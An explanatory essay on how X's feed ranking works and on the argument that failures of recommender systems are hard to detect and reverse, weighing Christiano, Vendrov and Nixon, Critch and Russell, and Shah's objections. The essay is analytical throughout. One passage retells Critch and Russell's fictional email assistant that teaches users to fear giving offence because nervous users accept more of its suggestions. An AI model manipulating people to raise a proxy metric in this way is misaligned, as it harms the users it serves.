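# Machine learning in social infrastructure: why failures of recommender systems are hard to detect and reverse

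## How a recommender system works and when it becomes infrastructure

A recommender system is software that picks and orders a few items for each user from a very large stock. Online shops use recommender systems to choose the products on a customer's front page, video services use them to suggest the next film, and social networks use them to fill the feed, the ordered stream of items that a user scrolls through. Most recommender systems use a statistical model that learns from records of past behaviour, such as what people clicked, liked or watched, to predict what a given person will do with the next item.

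Social networks originally used chronological feeds, which show posts from followed accounts, newest first, with no learned ranking. Twitter (now X) has let users choose between a ranked timeline and a chronological one since 2016. Ranked feeds have since become standard on Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and TikTok, each with more than a billion users. News, advertising, political campaigns and many people's incomes now depend partly on these feeds.

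One argument in AI safety and technology policy is that learning systems this deeply embedded in social life fail in ways that are hard to detect and slow to reverse. Judging that argument requires some knowledge of how recommender systems work. X offers the best view of this because it is the only major social network to have published parts of its ranking code, as Engadget reports in *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*. Other networks' feeds may differ in the details.

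### One post on its way to a reader

Suppose someone with a few hundred followers publishes a post on X, and a reader who doesn't follow them opens X a few minutes later. X's software first collects candidates, the posts that might go into the reader's feed. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), a study of how X's ranking spreads false stories, reports that in 2023 the software gathered roughly 1,500 candidates per request, about half of them from accounts the reader followed. The software takes posts by followed accounts from a store of recent posts. It finds posts by other accounts using a method that X (2026) describes in the documentation to its code. One neural network turns the reader's history into a list of numbers, a second network does the same for every post, and the software retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the reader's. A post that the software doesn't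 collect at this stage can't appear in the feed, however well it would have scored.

Filters then drop duplicates, posts the reader has already seen, and posts from accounts the reader has blocked or muted. For each remaining post, a larger model called Phoenix estimates the probability of each action the reader might take, such as a like, reply, repost, click, mute, block or report. X's documentation of May 2026 lists 15 such actions. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted walk-through of the August code, puts the number at about sixty. Nearly all of them are forms of engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, comments and watch time.

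Sixty probabilities do not yet make an order. To get one, the software multiplies each probability by a weight that X's engineers have chosen, and adds up the results:

score = Σ (weight × probability of the action)

Changing the weights can change the order of posts even when the posts and the reader stay the same. For example, post A has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment, while post B has a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a comment. With both weights at 1, A scores 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11 and B scores 0.04 + 0.03 = 0.07, so A ranks first. With a comment weighted 15 and a like still weighted 1, A scores 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25 and B scores 0.04 + 0.45 = 0.49, so B ranks first. B overtakes A as soon as a comment counts for more than three likes.

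X's actual weights are well past that point. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian security news site, lists the values that X published in August 2026: 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link and −234 for a report.

| Weights | Post A | Post B | On top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like 1, comment 1 | 0.11 | 0.07 | A |
| Like 1, comment 15 | 0.25 | 0.49 | B |
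| Like 0.5, comment 5 (X, August 2026) | 0.10 | 0.17 | B |

The last of X's numbers, the weight on reports, multiplies the predicted chance that this one reader will report the post. That chance is on average more than a thousand times smaller than the chance of a like. Many users read the weight to mean that one report cancels 468 likes, and X's engineers added a note to the code a day later to correct this, as Antipov recounts. The weight can still change the ranking when the predicted chance of a report is relatively high. If Phoenix gives post B a one-in-two-thousand chance of a report, B's score drops by 0.117 to 0.053, and B falls behind A.

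The score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of what people want. X can record a reply, but it has no direct record of whether the reader learned something or regretted the time spent, so the score has no weight for either.

After computing the sum, the system applies rules that engineers wrote by hand. Some are demotions, which lower the rank of certain content without removing it. X multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the reader does not follow its author. JOPR calculates a second reduction for authors who appear repeatedly: the second post keeps 62.5% of its score, the third 43.75%, and no post keeps less than 25%. If post B comes from an unfollowed author who already has one post in the ranking, its score falls from 0.17 to about 0.08, and A leads again. Other rules raise posts in the ranking. The software can lift one little-seen post by an author with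 fewer than 1,000 followers to around fifteenth place.

A separate set of visibility rules checks the labels on each post. A post labeled as suspected spam, for example, can stay visible to its author's followers but disappear from everyone else's recommendations. According to JOPR, the software selects 50 posts to allow for removals at this check, and shows 35. The program that places advertisements may then reorder the posts to keep ads from appearing next to unpleasant content.

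X logs what happens as the reader scrolls, and those logs become training data for the next version of the model. This creates a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs change the behaviour that it next learns from. Someone who sees a lot of football clicks on a lot of football, partly because it is there, and the model then predicts more clicks on football. Depending on the details, such a loop can amplify a small initial difference or damp it. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) describes a related effect from a 2023 field experiment. Exposure to X's ranked feed led people to follow conservative activist accounts, and they kept following them after the ranking was turned off.

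### How engineers choose a weight

The reply weight used to be 13.5, but it was 5 in X's published figures for August 2026. The formula can't show which number is better, so companies test such changes on users. An A/B test gives randomly chosen users a changed version and compares them with the rest. Twitter, at least historically, ran these tests on a platform called Duck Duck Goose to evaluate whether to ship a product, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?* from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. Such tests are good at measuring clicks over a few weeks, but they can miss slow effects or effects that pass from one user to another.

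A holdout is a slower test in which the company keeps a random group of users off a feature for a long time, for comparison. X's August code contains a narrower mechanism with the same name. It sorts pairs of one post and one reader into a hundred buckets and can withhold a set percentage of the pairs, which is zero by default. The company could use this to measure how missing certain posts affects a reader, but not how a year without the ranking would affect them.

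### Large models, and what outsiders can still read

The documentation that X published for its older system describes separate components, so an outsider could ask what each one contributed. One component sorted users into communities, another scored each account's reputation, and another estimated how likely two users were to interact. A small ranking model narrowed the set of candidates, and a larger one ranked those that remained.

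In January 2026 X published a replacement in which a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, makes the predictions from the reader's history of engagement. X's engineers adapted the transformer from Grok-1, a language model by Musk's company xAI. Other companies have taken similar approaches. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Zhai et al., 2024), from Meta, treats a user's past actions as a sequence for a large model to continue. *OneRec* (Deng et al., 2025), from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, replaces the separate steps of collecting and ranking candidates with a single generative model.

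X says it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". A hand-engineered feature is an input that engineers define themselves, such as a reputation score. The claim may well be fair for inputs, though Antipov finds that the old community-sorting component still helps to collect candidates in the August code. But the system applies many hand-built rules after the prediction. The weights, the 0.75 discount, the penalty for repeated authors and the lift for small accounts are all numbers that someone set by hand in a configuration file.

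Reading the source code now explains only part of how the feed works. Anyone can look up how much a reply counts in the ranking, but the code does not show why Phoenix gives a certain post a 3% chance of a reply from a certain reader. That depends on values the model learned during training, so somebody has to run the model on realistic data and observe what it does.

Whether X's releases allow auditing is in dispute. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Engadget before the August release that the published code was "redacted" and that auditing from it was "not really possible at all". *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the Hamburg media research institute Leibniz-HBI, raised a similar doubt because outsiders could not tell what role Grok played in ordering posts.

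The release of 13 August 2026 met part of this criticism. It added the working weights, the filters and the code that trains Phoenix, and made the published codebase 10 to 15 times larger. ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026) relays X's account that outside researchers trained and ran the scoring model on their own before publication. That is a real advance on reading code, but the data X supplies for such experiments is synthetic, so a model trained on it has not learned what the live model learned from real users. Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports that X also held back the Grok systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules, because spammers would use them to evade detection. The reason is sensible, but it means outsiders can see how a label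 affects a post without being able to see why the post received it.

The published system also keeps changing. Musk announced that X would update its algorithm "every 24 to 48 hours". *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) checked its claims against one frozen version of the code and used Anthropic's Claude models to trace references from file to file.

Publishing a ranking weight may reveal little about its effect. Twitter's 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers by two to four. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* warns against reading this as two to four times the audience, because a higher score brings more readers, their reactions alter later scores, and the total effect depends on the user and the post. Only Twitter could know the size of the boost, and only if it had run an A/B test. The August release is therefore most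 useful for learning X's ranking rules, such as whether it discounts posts from strangers, and is a starting point for studying their effects.

### What makes a feed infrastructure

A feed of posts is less obviously infrastructure than a water pipe or a power grid. In *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure*, the sociologists of technology Star and Ruhleder (1996) studied a computer system for a scattered community of biologists and wrote a now-standard list of infrastructure's properties. Three of them matter most for feeds: other people build on the infrastructure, they use it by default, and they don't notice it until it breaks. Star and Ruhleder also insisted that a thing is infrastructure for someone, in relation to what that person is trying to do. In *Infrastructure studies meet platform studies in the age of Google and Facebook*, Plantin, Lagoze and colleagues (2018) applied the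 idea to the large platforms. They argued that these had gained much of the reach and indispensability of infrastructure while each remained under the control of a single company.

Many people rely on feeds. Gauthier and colleagues cite figures showing that half of US adults get news from social media at least sometimes, and a quarter name it as their primary source. These figures cover social media as a whole, including chronological feeds and direct visits to accounts, so they are an upper limit on how many people get news through ranked feeds. Publishers who want to reach those readers have to take the ranking into account, and the same researchers found that X's ranking demotes posts by traditional media. Marketers and writers spent years guessing at X's weights before they could read them. The August code also contains a filter for Brazil's 2026 elections, which X added to comply with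 Brazilian electoral law.

Use by default is easier to show. X opens on the ranked feed unless the user changes it. When Gauthier and colleagues surveyed active US users in the summer of 2023, 76% were on the ranked feed and 24% on the chronological one. The respondents belonged to a paid survey panel and reported their own settings, and the 76% includes both people who prefer the ranking and people who never changed the setting. Users can leave the ranked feed by tapping a tab, which makes it easier to replace than a household's water supply. They can also move to rival networks. Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Opens The Black Box* cites estimates by the traffic analysts Similarweb that X had 125 million daily users in January 2026 and Meta's Threads had 141.5 million.

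Any one feed is therefore rather weak infrastructure for an individual reader. A newspaper or shop can leave too, but its audience stays behind, and it can't control which tab that audience opens. Star and Ruhleder's point that infrastructure is relative to a person applies here, since a feed that is a pastime for a reader can be what a business relies on to reach its audience.

Infrastructure usually goes unnoticed until it breaks, and this is where the comparison with X's feed is weakest. People do notice the feed, and have complained for years about political bias and shadowbanning, which means quietly cutting a user's reach. X presented the August release as a response that would let people "answer for themselves whether a platform is limiting their reach" (statement reproduced in Hutchinson, 2026, *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*). But users have no reliable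 sign that the feed has broken down. Everyone on a street notices a power cut immediately, whereas an author whose post carries a spam label still sees the post on her own profile and still gets replies from her followers. She loses only strangers, whom she would never have known about. X has begun to test a page where authors can look up such labels, at first for a random selection of accounts at least a year old. Readers have no comparable tool. If a weight is badly wrong, they still see 35 posts, and they can't compare them with the feed that a better weight would have produced.

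## The argument that embedded learning systems resist correction

Readers who can't see that a ranking weight is wrong are unlikely to ask anyone to change it. That alone is a reason to expect some failures of a feed to last, and writers on AI risk have added several more. Together they make an argument with five premises and a conclusion:

1. The system optimises a proxy, such as X's engagement score.
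2. Its outputs change the people and institutions whose behaviour it learns from.
3. The harm builds up gradually and across many people.
4. No single party controls the whole or answers for it.
5. People come to depend on the system, so withdrawing it is costly.
6. Errors therefore last longer and grow larger than they do in ordinary software.

When ordinary software such as a payroll program underpays an employee, she can check her payslip against her contract. Her employer knows which program made the mistake and can mostly settle the matter with a patch and some back pay. A recommender system's feed has no comparable standard for what it should have shown. If its readers get angrier over two years, the cause may be the ranking, the news, or the readers themselves, who may have trained the ranking to favor content that makes them angry.

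"Correction" here includes discovering that a system is wrong, showing that the error caused the harm, persuading the company to change the software, making the change, and dealing with the effects left behind. The change itself can be small, since X's engineers can change a weight by editing one number in a file. The argument's premises concern the other steps: a bad proxy and gradual harm delay discovery, feedback obscures the cause, and divided control and dependence slow the response. Any one of these could slow correction without the others.

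### Goals that are easy to measure

The best-known account of the first premise is the essay *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019). In its example, someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages on him and see which ones work. Helping Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice is harder, because no quick measurement shows that he decided well. Machine learning widens this gap because it can search an enormous number of strategies for any goal that gives fast feedback. A critical response, *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, restates the worry as a concern that measurable goals will be pursued long after they have stopped tracking what people want.

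In Christiano's account, people at first notice the problems, improve the proxies and restrict the worst abuses. But as the systems grow more complex, repairing them becomes too hard for human reasoning and has to proceed by trial and error towards some other measurable target. A police force that aims to reduce complaints may end up suppressing them, and an oversight body that counts complaints would then see an improvement. Eventually, millions of other optimisers pursuing their own simple goals obstruct large repairs. Christiano thinks people may never agree that things have gone wrong, because many will be getting richer and informed observers will have real grounds for disagreement.

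This is a forecast about an economy run largely by AI, and it comes with no data. It describes what failure would look like if it happened, but Christiano says in the comments that his median outcome is people solving the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. Carl Shulman, another writer on AI risk, replied that slow, partial failure seemed unstable to him. He argued that people with reasonably well-aligned AI would use it to build better AI and would "largely reverse things like Facebook click-maximization manipulation", while people who had lost the power to do so would lose nearly everything else too. If Shulman is right, feeds are a temporary problem that better tools will fix. People who expect gradual disempowerment and people who see AI as a normal technology have the same disagreement about AI as a whole.

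Vendrov and Nixon, in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* (2019), applied the worry to existing products. They wrote for effective altruists, who try to direct money and work where it does the most good. They argued that the big recommender systems optimise clicks, time spent and daily active users, which correlate only weakly with what users care about. By "aligning" a recommender system, they meant moving it closer to what users would want if they had more information and more time to think.

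If aligned recommender systems would be so much better, why hadn't companies already built them? Vendrov and Nixon considered three structural reasons:

- Aligned systems aren't worth much money.
- They are extremely difficult and expensive to build.
- The solution is a public good, so each company would rather let someone else pay for the research.

Vendrov and Nixon favoured a mix of difficulty and the public-good problem. Their precedent was the 2012 image-recognition network AlexNet, which Google neither invented nor funded but followed with huge investments once it worked. On this view, companies will switch as soon as someone shows that an aligned recommender system is practical and profitable. Vendrov and Nixon guessed that 10 to 30 researchers working for three to five years could make this happen three years sooner. They saw a roughly 30% chance that their model was wrong in a way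 that dramatically undermined the analysis.

They agree with Christiano about what is wrong with the proxy but are far more hopeful about fixing it. In their account, a feed stays wrong because too few people have worked on it, and nothing in the system resists correction.

They also tried to put a size on the harm. Facebook users spent about a billion hours a day on the site in 2017, YouTube claimed more than a billion in 2019, and Netflix counted 140 million in 2017. Vendrov and Nixon worked with a total of 2.4 billion hours a day, which is 100 million people watching or scrolling at any given moment, or 100 million person-years per year. If better recommendations made that time 1% better, the gain would be

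100 million person-years × 0.01 = 1 million quality-adjusted life years per year,

where one such unit is a year of life in full health. The calculation shows how a tiny error becomes a large one when it reaches enough people, and why delay matters, since each further year costs another million. But the 1% is a guess that seemed conservative to them. They said the true figure could easily be two orders of magnitude higher or lower, which is a range from 10,000 to 100 million.

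Advocates of "short-term AI alignment", meaning work on algorithms already in use, argued in 2020 that YouTube's recommender system controlled the flow of information more than any other algorithm did. They said it drove 70% of the billion hours of video watched on the site each day. They also considered the effects of what it left out. Measles, for example, killed 140,000 people in 2018 although a vaccine exists. If better information could have prevented a tenth of those deaths, better recommendations might have saved up to 14,000 lives.

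The tenth is hypothetical, but the point about omissions adds to the argument. Nobody misses a vaccination video that never appeared in their feed, so this kind of error produces no complaints. However, if omissions count as errors, almost every feed fails, because it could nearly always have shown something more useful.

### Harms that nobody in particular caused

In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) sort the ways AI could harm a whole society by who is accountable, using a series of yes-or-no questions. If no unified group is primarily accountable for creating the technology, the harm comes from diffusion of responsibility. If there is such a group, the remaining questions are whether it expected a major impact, expected harm, and intended harm. The answers separate impacts that are bigger than expected, impacts that are worse than expected, wilful indifference, and deliberate use as a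 weapon by criminals or states.

Their example of diffused responsibility is the flash crash of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. Nobody had planned the crash, so it is good evidence that harm can arise without a culprit. But it gives little support to the claim that such harm is slow to correct, because people noticed it immediately and reversed the damage. An earlier essay by Critch, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, describes more extreme scenarios in which humanity dies out and no single human or machine is the cause.

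A feed fits this category less well than the argument needs. One company writes X's ranking code and sets its weights, so the answer to the first question on Critch and Russell's list is yes. The fourth premise therefore needs a narrower basis. *No One to Blame* (2026), a framework of conditions under which nobody can be held to account for an AI system, describes how teams, roles and levels of management can dilute responsibility inside a single organisation. Outside the company, publishers and campaigns adapt to the ranking, which then learns partly from their posts. The law may also leave a gap. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) treats as an open question whether social media companies should answer for recommendations that promote extremism, and warns that developers who expect no penalty have less reason to be careful. The company still controls the ranking, but these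 conditions make it harder to say which consequences it should answer for.

Critch and Russell's stories about companies that do control their products are closer to the case of feeds. In one, an email assistant suggests replies and learns from which ones users send. Users accept more suggestions when the assistant makes them nervous, so it gradually teaches them to keep secrets and fear giving offence. It takes years for everyone to notice, and the developers wish they had asked users how they felt about their email. The story combines a proxy, a feedback loop and a slow, widespread harm, and one company is accountable throughout. But it is fiction, and shows only that the premises can all be true at once.

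Critch and Russell also compare algorithms to food. Small amounts of lead in food can slowly damage mental health, although nobody could detect the lead in any one meal. This collective harm shows only across many people, and regulators dealt with it by testing food and requiring records. The comparison is hopeful because a society can correct a harm that no individual can perceive, as long as someone is responsible for measuring it.

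Critch and Russell fear that people could come to depend on an AI industry that harms them, much as some ants that feed on acacia trees lose the ability to digest anything else and end up guarding the trees. They point to how hard it has been to regulate oil and tobacco. But neither industry depended on machine learning to resist reform, and much of the delay came from money and lobbying.

Dependence is also a greater obstacle to switching a system off than to changing it. YouTube's recommender system originally maximised clicks, and YouTube later changed it to learn from what users said about videos as well, without anyone having to give up the site. The fifth premise is therefore strongest when the only adequate remedy is to remove the ranking altogether, or when a business has built itself around the current one.

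### The objection that the harm was never shown

This argument assumes that there is a substantial harm to correct. Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, challenged that assumption in a comment on Vendrov and Nixon's essay and later in a longer note on popular arguments against recommender systems.

Vendrov and Nixon wrote that recommender systems were extremely addictive, harmed relationships, reduced cognitive capacity and radicalised people politically. Shah checked the four links they gave as support. Two were news articles, which he ignores on principle. The third was a study of what users believe about Facebook's algorithm, and if anything it described people using Facebook to maintain their relationships. The fourth was a paper on phones and cognitive capacity, and Shah asked why anyone should blame recommender systems for that effect when email could be just as responsible. He had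 also seen specific arguments against the claim about radicalisation. He was not convinced either way about whether there was a major problem.

Shah's second point was that a change isn't good just because it affects a huge number of people. If a change to a feed is as likely to hurt each user as to help them by the same amount, its expected value is zero no matter how many users there are. Without a specific problem to solve, he argued, it is very hard to know even whether a change would help or hurt overall.

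One author replied that some changes would help in most circumstances, such as optimising for what users endorse on reflection. Shah described ways this could go wrong. A model trained on a few thousand such judgments might put a high value on terrible content unlike anything in its examples. The people who gave the judgments might not represent other users, and might rule out "unvirtuous" fun, so that others would find the service dull and leave. A feed that took instructions in plain language might help people find endless evidence that their political opponents are awful. These examples are hypothetical too, but his point requires only that they be plausible.

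He also asked why altruistic outsiders should expect to do better than the people already working at these companies. He could see an advantage only where a company's incentives lead it away from what is good, with real consequences, and he thought nobody had shown that this happens.

The longer note adds two arguments about evidence. The first is that many of the alleged harms existed before recommender systems. The second is that WhatsApp, a messaging service with no ranked feed, serves as a rough comparison group, so critics who cite the lynchings linked to it weaken the case against ranking. Shah also wouldn't defer to specialists who think there is a problem, because as far as he could tell, bad arguments had drawn them into the field. That doesn't seem like enough reason to set their conclusions aside, though he did say he would engage with any arguments they gave.

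Vendrov and Nixon conceded the main point in a note added to their essay on 18 October 2021, writing that the evidence for concrete harms from recommender systems "is quite weak and speculative". They also wrote that their main argument did not strongly depend on the passage. This was fair for their purposes, because they mostly cared about recommender systems as practice for aligning more powerful AI. It is a weaker defense of the estimate of a million life years, which relies on the 1% figure and so needs evidence for it.

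The concession weakens the argument about slow correction more. The argument's third premise is that there is a harm and that it is hard to see. Anyone who accepts both claims can explain away a study that finds no harm, so the premise needs a test that it could fail. New evidence has also appeared since 2021. In the 2023 field experiment on X, the ranked feed's effect on whom people followed persisted after the ranking was turned off, as the argument predicts, but this does not establish that the effect is harmful.

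### Three explanations for slow correction

Suppose a feed has drawn complaints for years but still looks much the same. According to the argument, this is because its errors are hard to see and trace, even for people who are trying.

Critch and Russell's category of wilful indifference suggests another explanation. In their story, a company's automated A/B tests show that it gains users when users create problems for one another that only its tools can solve. Some employees object, but the company never finds a convenient time to change a profitable strategy. One employee arranges an outside audit, but the auditors can't make sense of the testing system and find no fault. In this explanation, the people in charge know enough to act but make money by not acting, and the system's opacity still protects them from outside scrutiny.

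A third explanation, which follows from Shah's position, is that little has changed because there was little to fix. A Netflix engineer who commented on Vendrov and Nixon's essay leaned toward this view. He didn't know how to measure whether a recommender system was aligned, and it wasn't obvious to him that Netflix or YouTube was doing anything wrong. He said that people claim to want uplifting documentaries but then watch crime shows, and asked what it would reveal about their true preferences if Netflix followed their stated wishes and more of them cancelled.

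The three explanations lead to different expectations at each step of a correction:

| Step | Errors are hard to see | Errors are profitable | There is little to correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | Company researchers with full data find the harm late or miss it | Company staff find the harm early, and outsiders find it late | Good studies keep finding small or mixed effects |
| Tracing | Full access to data still leaves the cause in doubt | The company's own experiments identify the cause | The same troubles appear where there is no ranking |
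| Acting | The company acts soon after it understands the cause | The company puts off costly fixes until outsiders force them | The company makes changes mainly to satisfy critics |
| Reversing | Effects persist after the change, or new ones appear | The fix works, but the company weakens it once pressure fades | The change does little, or makes the feed worse |

Some common observations fit more than one explanation. Both Shah and someone who believes in slow, hidden harm would expect a short experiment to find no effect. Longer experiments on whole communities would distinguish the two views, since the measured effect should grow as the method improves only if the harm exists. A company that changes its feed after bad press could be giving up a harmful but profitable practice, or could simply want the criticism to stop. Shah made this point about campaigners who treat every change by a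 tech company as proof that they were right. The effect of the change on users is better evidence than the company's decision to make it.

Internal records are the best way to tell whether an error persisted because it was hidden or because it was profitable. If a company's researchers identified a harm and its cause, but managers rejected a workable fix because it would reduce engagement, the technology did not delay the correction. The technology probably did delay it if the researchers had all the data and still disagreed about the cause for years.

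Another test is to compare services that earn money in different ways. The Netflix engineer argued that his company has an incentive to maximise subscriptions rather than viewing time, so it should want roughly what its customers are willing to pay for. If profit explains slow correction, services funded by subscriptions should correct time-wasting recommendations sooner than services that sell advertising by the view. If the cause is instead that errors are hard to see, both should be slow. If Vendrov and Nixon are right, companies of either kind will also adopt a better design quickly once someone else has paid to prove that it works.

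Each explanation can also be right about a different failure of the same feed. A company might fix a crash within an hour, spend years unable to tell whether its ranking makes people lonely, and know that its notifications keep teenagers up at night.

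## Deciding whether a feed has failed

Before anyone can correct a feed, someone has to decide that it has failed, and the answer depends on what they compare it with. A feed can fail in three ways, and each needs its own yardstick:

- A malfunction is a failure in which the system does not do what its operator specified, so the yardstick is the specification. If an engineer at X dropped the minus sign from the weight of −234 on reports, the feed would start to favour posts that readers were likely to report. Anyone who compared the live weights with the intended ones could find the mistake.
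- A wrong objective is a failure in which the system does what the operator specified, but that isn't what users or society want. The yardstick is what users endorse on reflection, meaning what they would still want after thinking about it.
- A collective harm shows only across many users, and nobody could find it by reading one person's feed. The yardstick is the effect on groups and institutions, such as how hostile voters of two parties are to each other. EU law has its own version of this yardstick, called systemic risk.

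A feed can meet its specification and still miss the operator's own goals. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* explains that engineers need a proxy for a goal such as keeping people entertained, because the software can't use the goal itself to choose the next post. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which summarises a workshop with experts from seven large platforms, describes goals at four levels: company-wide numbers such as daily active users, team targets over 6 to 12 months, launch tests of a week or two, and the predicted clicks in the ranking formula. In 2012 YouTube switched from ranking for clicks to ranking for a mixture of clicks and watch time. The old ranking had done what YouTube's engineers specified, but clicks alone were the wrong objective even for YouTube.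 After the switch, clicks fell at first, but in the long run more people kept coming back.

### Watch time and endorsed time

Suppose a feed can show either a gossip video or a bicycle-repair video. People watch the gossip video for 60 seconds on average, and 20% of them are glad they did. They watch the repair video for 30 seconds on average, and 80% are glad they did.

| Video | Seconds watched | Viewers glad they watched | Seconds watched and endorsed |
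|---|---|---|---|
| Gossip | 60 | 20% | 60 × 0.20 = 12 |
| Repair | 30 | 80% | 30 × 0.80 = 24 |

The gossip video ranks first by watch time, but the repair video has twice as much endorsed time. If the operator specified watch time, a feed led by the gossip video succeeds by the operator's standard but fails by the users'.

The calculation assumes that glad and sorry viewers watched for equally long. It also counts regretted seconds as zero, though they might be a loss. Subtracting them would give the gossip video 12 − 48 = −36 and the repair video 24 − 6 = 18. The survey doesn't need to be very precise, since even without this subtraction, 40% of the gossip video's viewers would have to be glad for it to match the repair video. Comparing videos with closer scores would require better data.

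Endorsed time can also miss collective harms. If the repair video teaches people to fit their brakes badly, its viewers may like it and still cause accidents. *Ranking by engagement* (2023), an insider's account of how platforms order their feeds, notes that people often rate misinformation as "informative" and worth their time.

### How more engagement can mean less benefit

People sometimes spend a minute on something they aren't glad to have watched. To explain why, *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a feed to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing a guest empty it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping that someone would take them away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

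Kleinberg and colleagues model each user as two decision-makers, an impulsive system 1 and a forward-looking system 2. The user sees items one after another. With probability p, the content's "moreishness", an item appeals to system 1, and the user moves on to the next item without thinking. Otherwise system 2 decides whether to stay. While system 2 is interested, it gets an average value of v from each item but gives up W, the value of what the user could have been doing instead. After each item, it stays interested with probability q, the content's "span".

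A visit then has two phases. System 2 is interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After that it wants to leave, but system 1 keeps the user there for another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each of these costs W. Adding the phases gives

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Moreishness therefore lengthens the visit and reduces the benefit. With W = 1, v = 2 and q = 0.9, the formulas give these results:

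| Moreishness (p) | Items per visit | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 10/11 (about 0.909) | 20 | 0 |
| Anything higher | 0 | 0 (the user stops visiting) |

A company that watched only the middle column would see steady improvement until the user suddenly quit. The company's best result, 20 items per visit, comes exactly when the user gains nothing. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this always happens in their model when only moreishness changes.

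The company could also reach 20 items by making its content interesting for longer. With q = 0.95 and no moreishness, the visit is again 20 items long, but the benefit is 20. An A/B test that measures visit length can't distinguish this improvement from the harmful change.

Moreish content isn't always bad for people either, because it may also be better. If the average value of an item rises from 2 to 3 as p goes from 0 to 1, the benefit increases from 10 to about 14.7 at p = 0.68, then falls to zero at about p = 0.95, which is again where engagement peaks.

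In this model, the company wants to help its users but harms them because it misreads their behaviour. So a company can choose the wrong objective without a profit motive, although a profit motive would make the problem harder to fix. The model isn't based on data, so it shows that engagement and benefit can diverge, but not how moreish any real feed is. It also assumes that users correctly predict how much a visit will benefit them. People who overestimate the benefit could keep returning even though the visits leave them worse off.

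### What Twitter users said they wanted

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested Twitter's ranking against users' answers about the tweets it showed them. In February 2023 they recruited 806 US Twitter users, who installed a browser extension. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets in the ranked feed and the first ten in the chronological feed. They then showed the user both sets in random order and asked questions about every tweet, including whether the user wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

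The table shows the ranked feed's results relative to the chronological feed's. Differences are in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely answers varied in the chronological feed.

| Outcome | Difference, ranked minus chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 SD |
| Anger expressed by authors, political tweets only | +0.75 SD |
| Partisanship of the tweet | +0.24 SD |
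| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's feeling about the other side | −0.17 SD |
| Reader wants tweets like this | +0.06 SD |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 SD |

Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the ranked feed, so it succeeded by the company's measure. Judged by what users said they wanted, it succeeded very narrowly overall and failed on political tweets. An overall verdict on a feed can therefore hide opposite results for different kinds of content.

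Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that each user had rated highest. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's ranking, but almost all of the drop in partisanship came from showing fewer tweets by the other side. The feed contained less hostility towards the reader's own side and about as much towards the other side. A feed like this could please its readers and still fail when judged by how political groups get along. The researchers avoided most of this problem when they broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, but they were then also ranking by a goal they had chosen themselves.

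This exercise is limited by its small pool of tweets, about half of which had already been selected for engagement. Readers might have welcomed polite tweets from the other side if the pool had included more of them. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole, and the study covered only one point in time. Rating twenty tweets in a row is also a fairly hurried way to reflect on them.

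Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, judged X's feed by its users' values. They asked 715 US users how much they cared about values such as tradition, caring and personal achievement. The values in posts from accounts these users followed tended to match their own, with an average rank correlation of 0.302, where 1 would be a perfect match and −1 a perfect reversal. The correlation was −0.150 for the values that X's ranking amplified among those posts. It was −0.229 for Democrats and −0.041 for Republicans, though a replication found a slightly positive correlation for Republicans.

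The posts people liked and reposted matched their values well, but the posts they replied to matched much less, and those that Democrats replied to went slightly against their values. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people reply to argue, and that the ranking, which weights replies heavily, then learns to show them more posts to argue with. They haven't tested this causally, and their data on participants' own actions came from only 149 people. A mismatch with people's values also isn't always a failure, because they may want to read posts they disagree with.

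### The case for engagement

Defenders of engagement can point out that what people choose to watch is at least real behaviour. When researchers moved users to a roughly chronological feed for three months in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Practitioners with long experience at large platforms argue in Lawfare that engagement alone doesn't describe what these systems do. According to *Ranking by engagement*, company executives care most about retention, meaning whether people keep coming back, and would give up a lot of engagement to get it. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, states the economist's usual assumption that higher retention should reflect greater consumer welfare.

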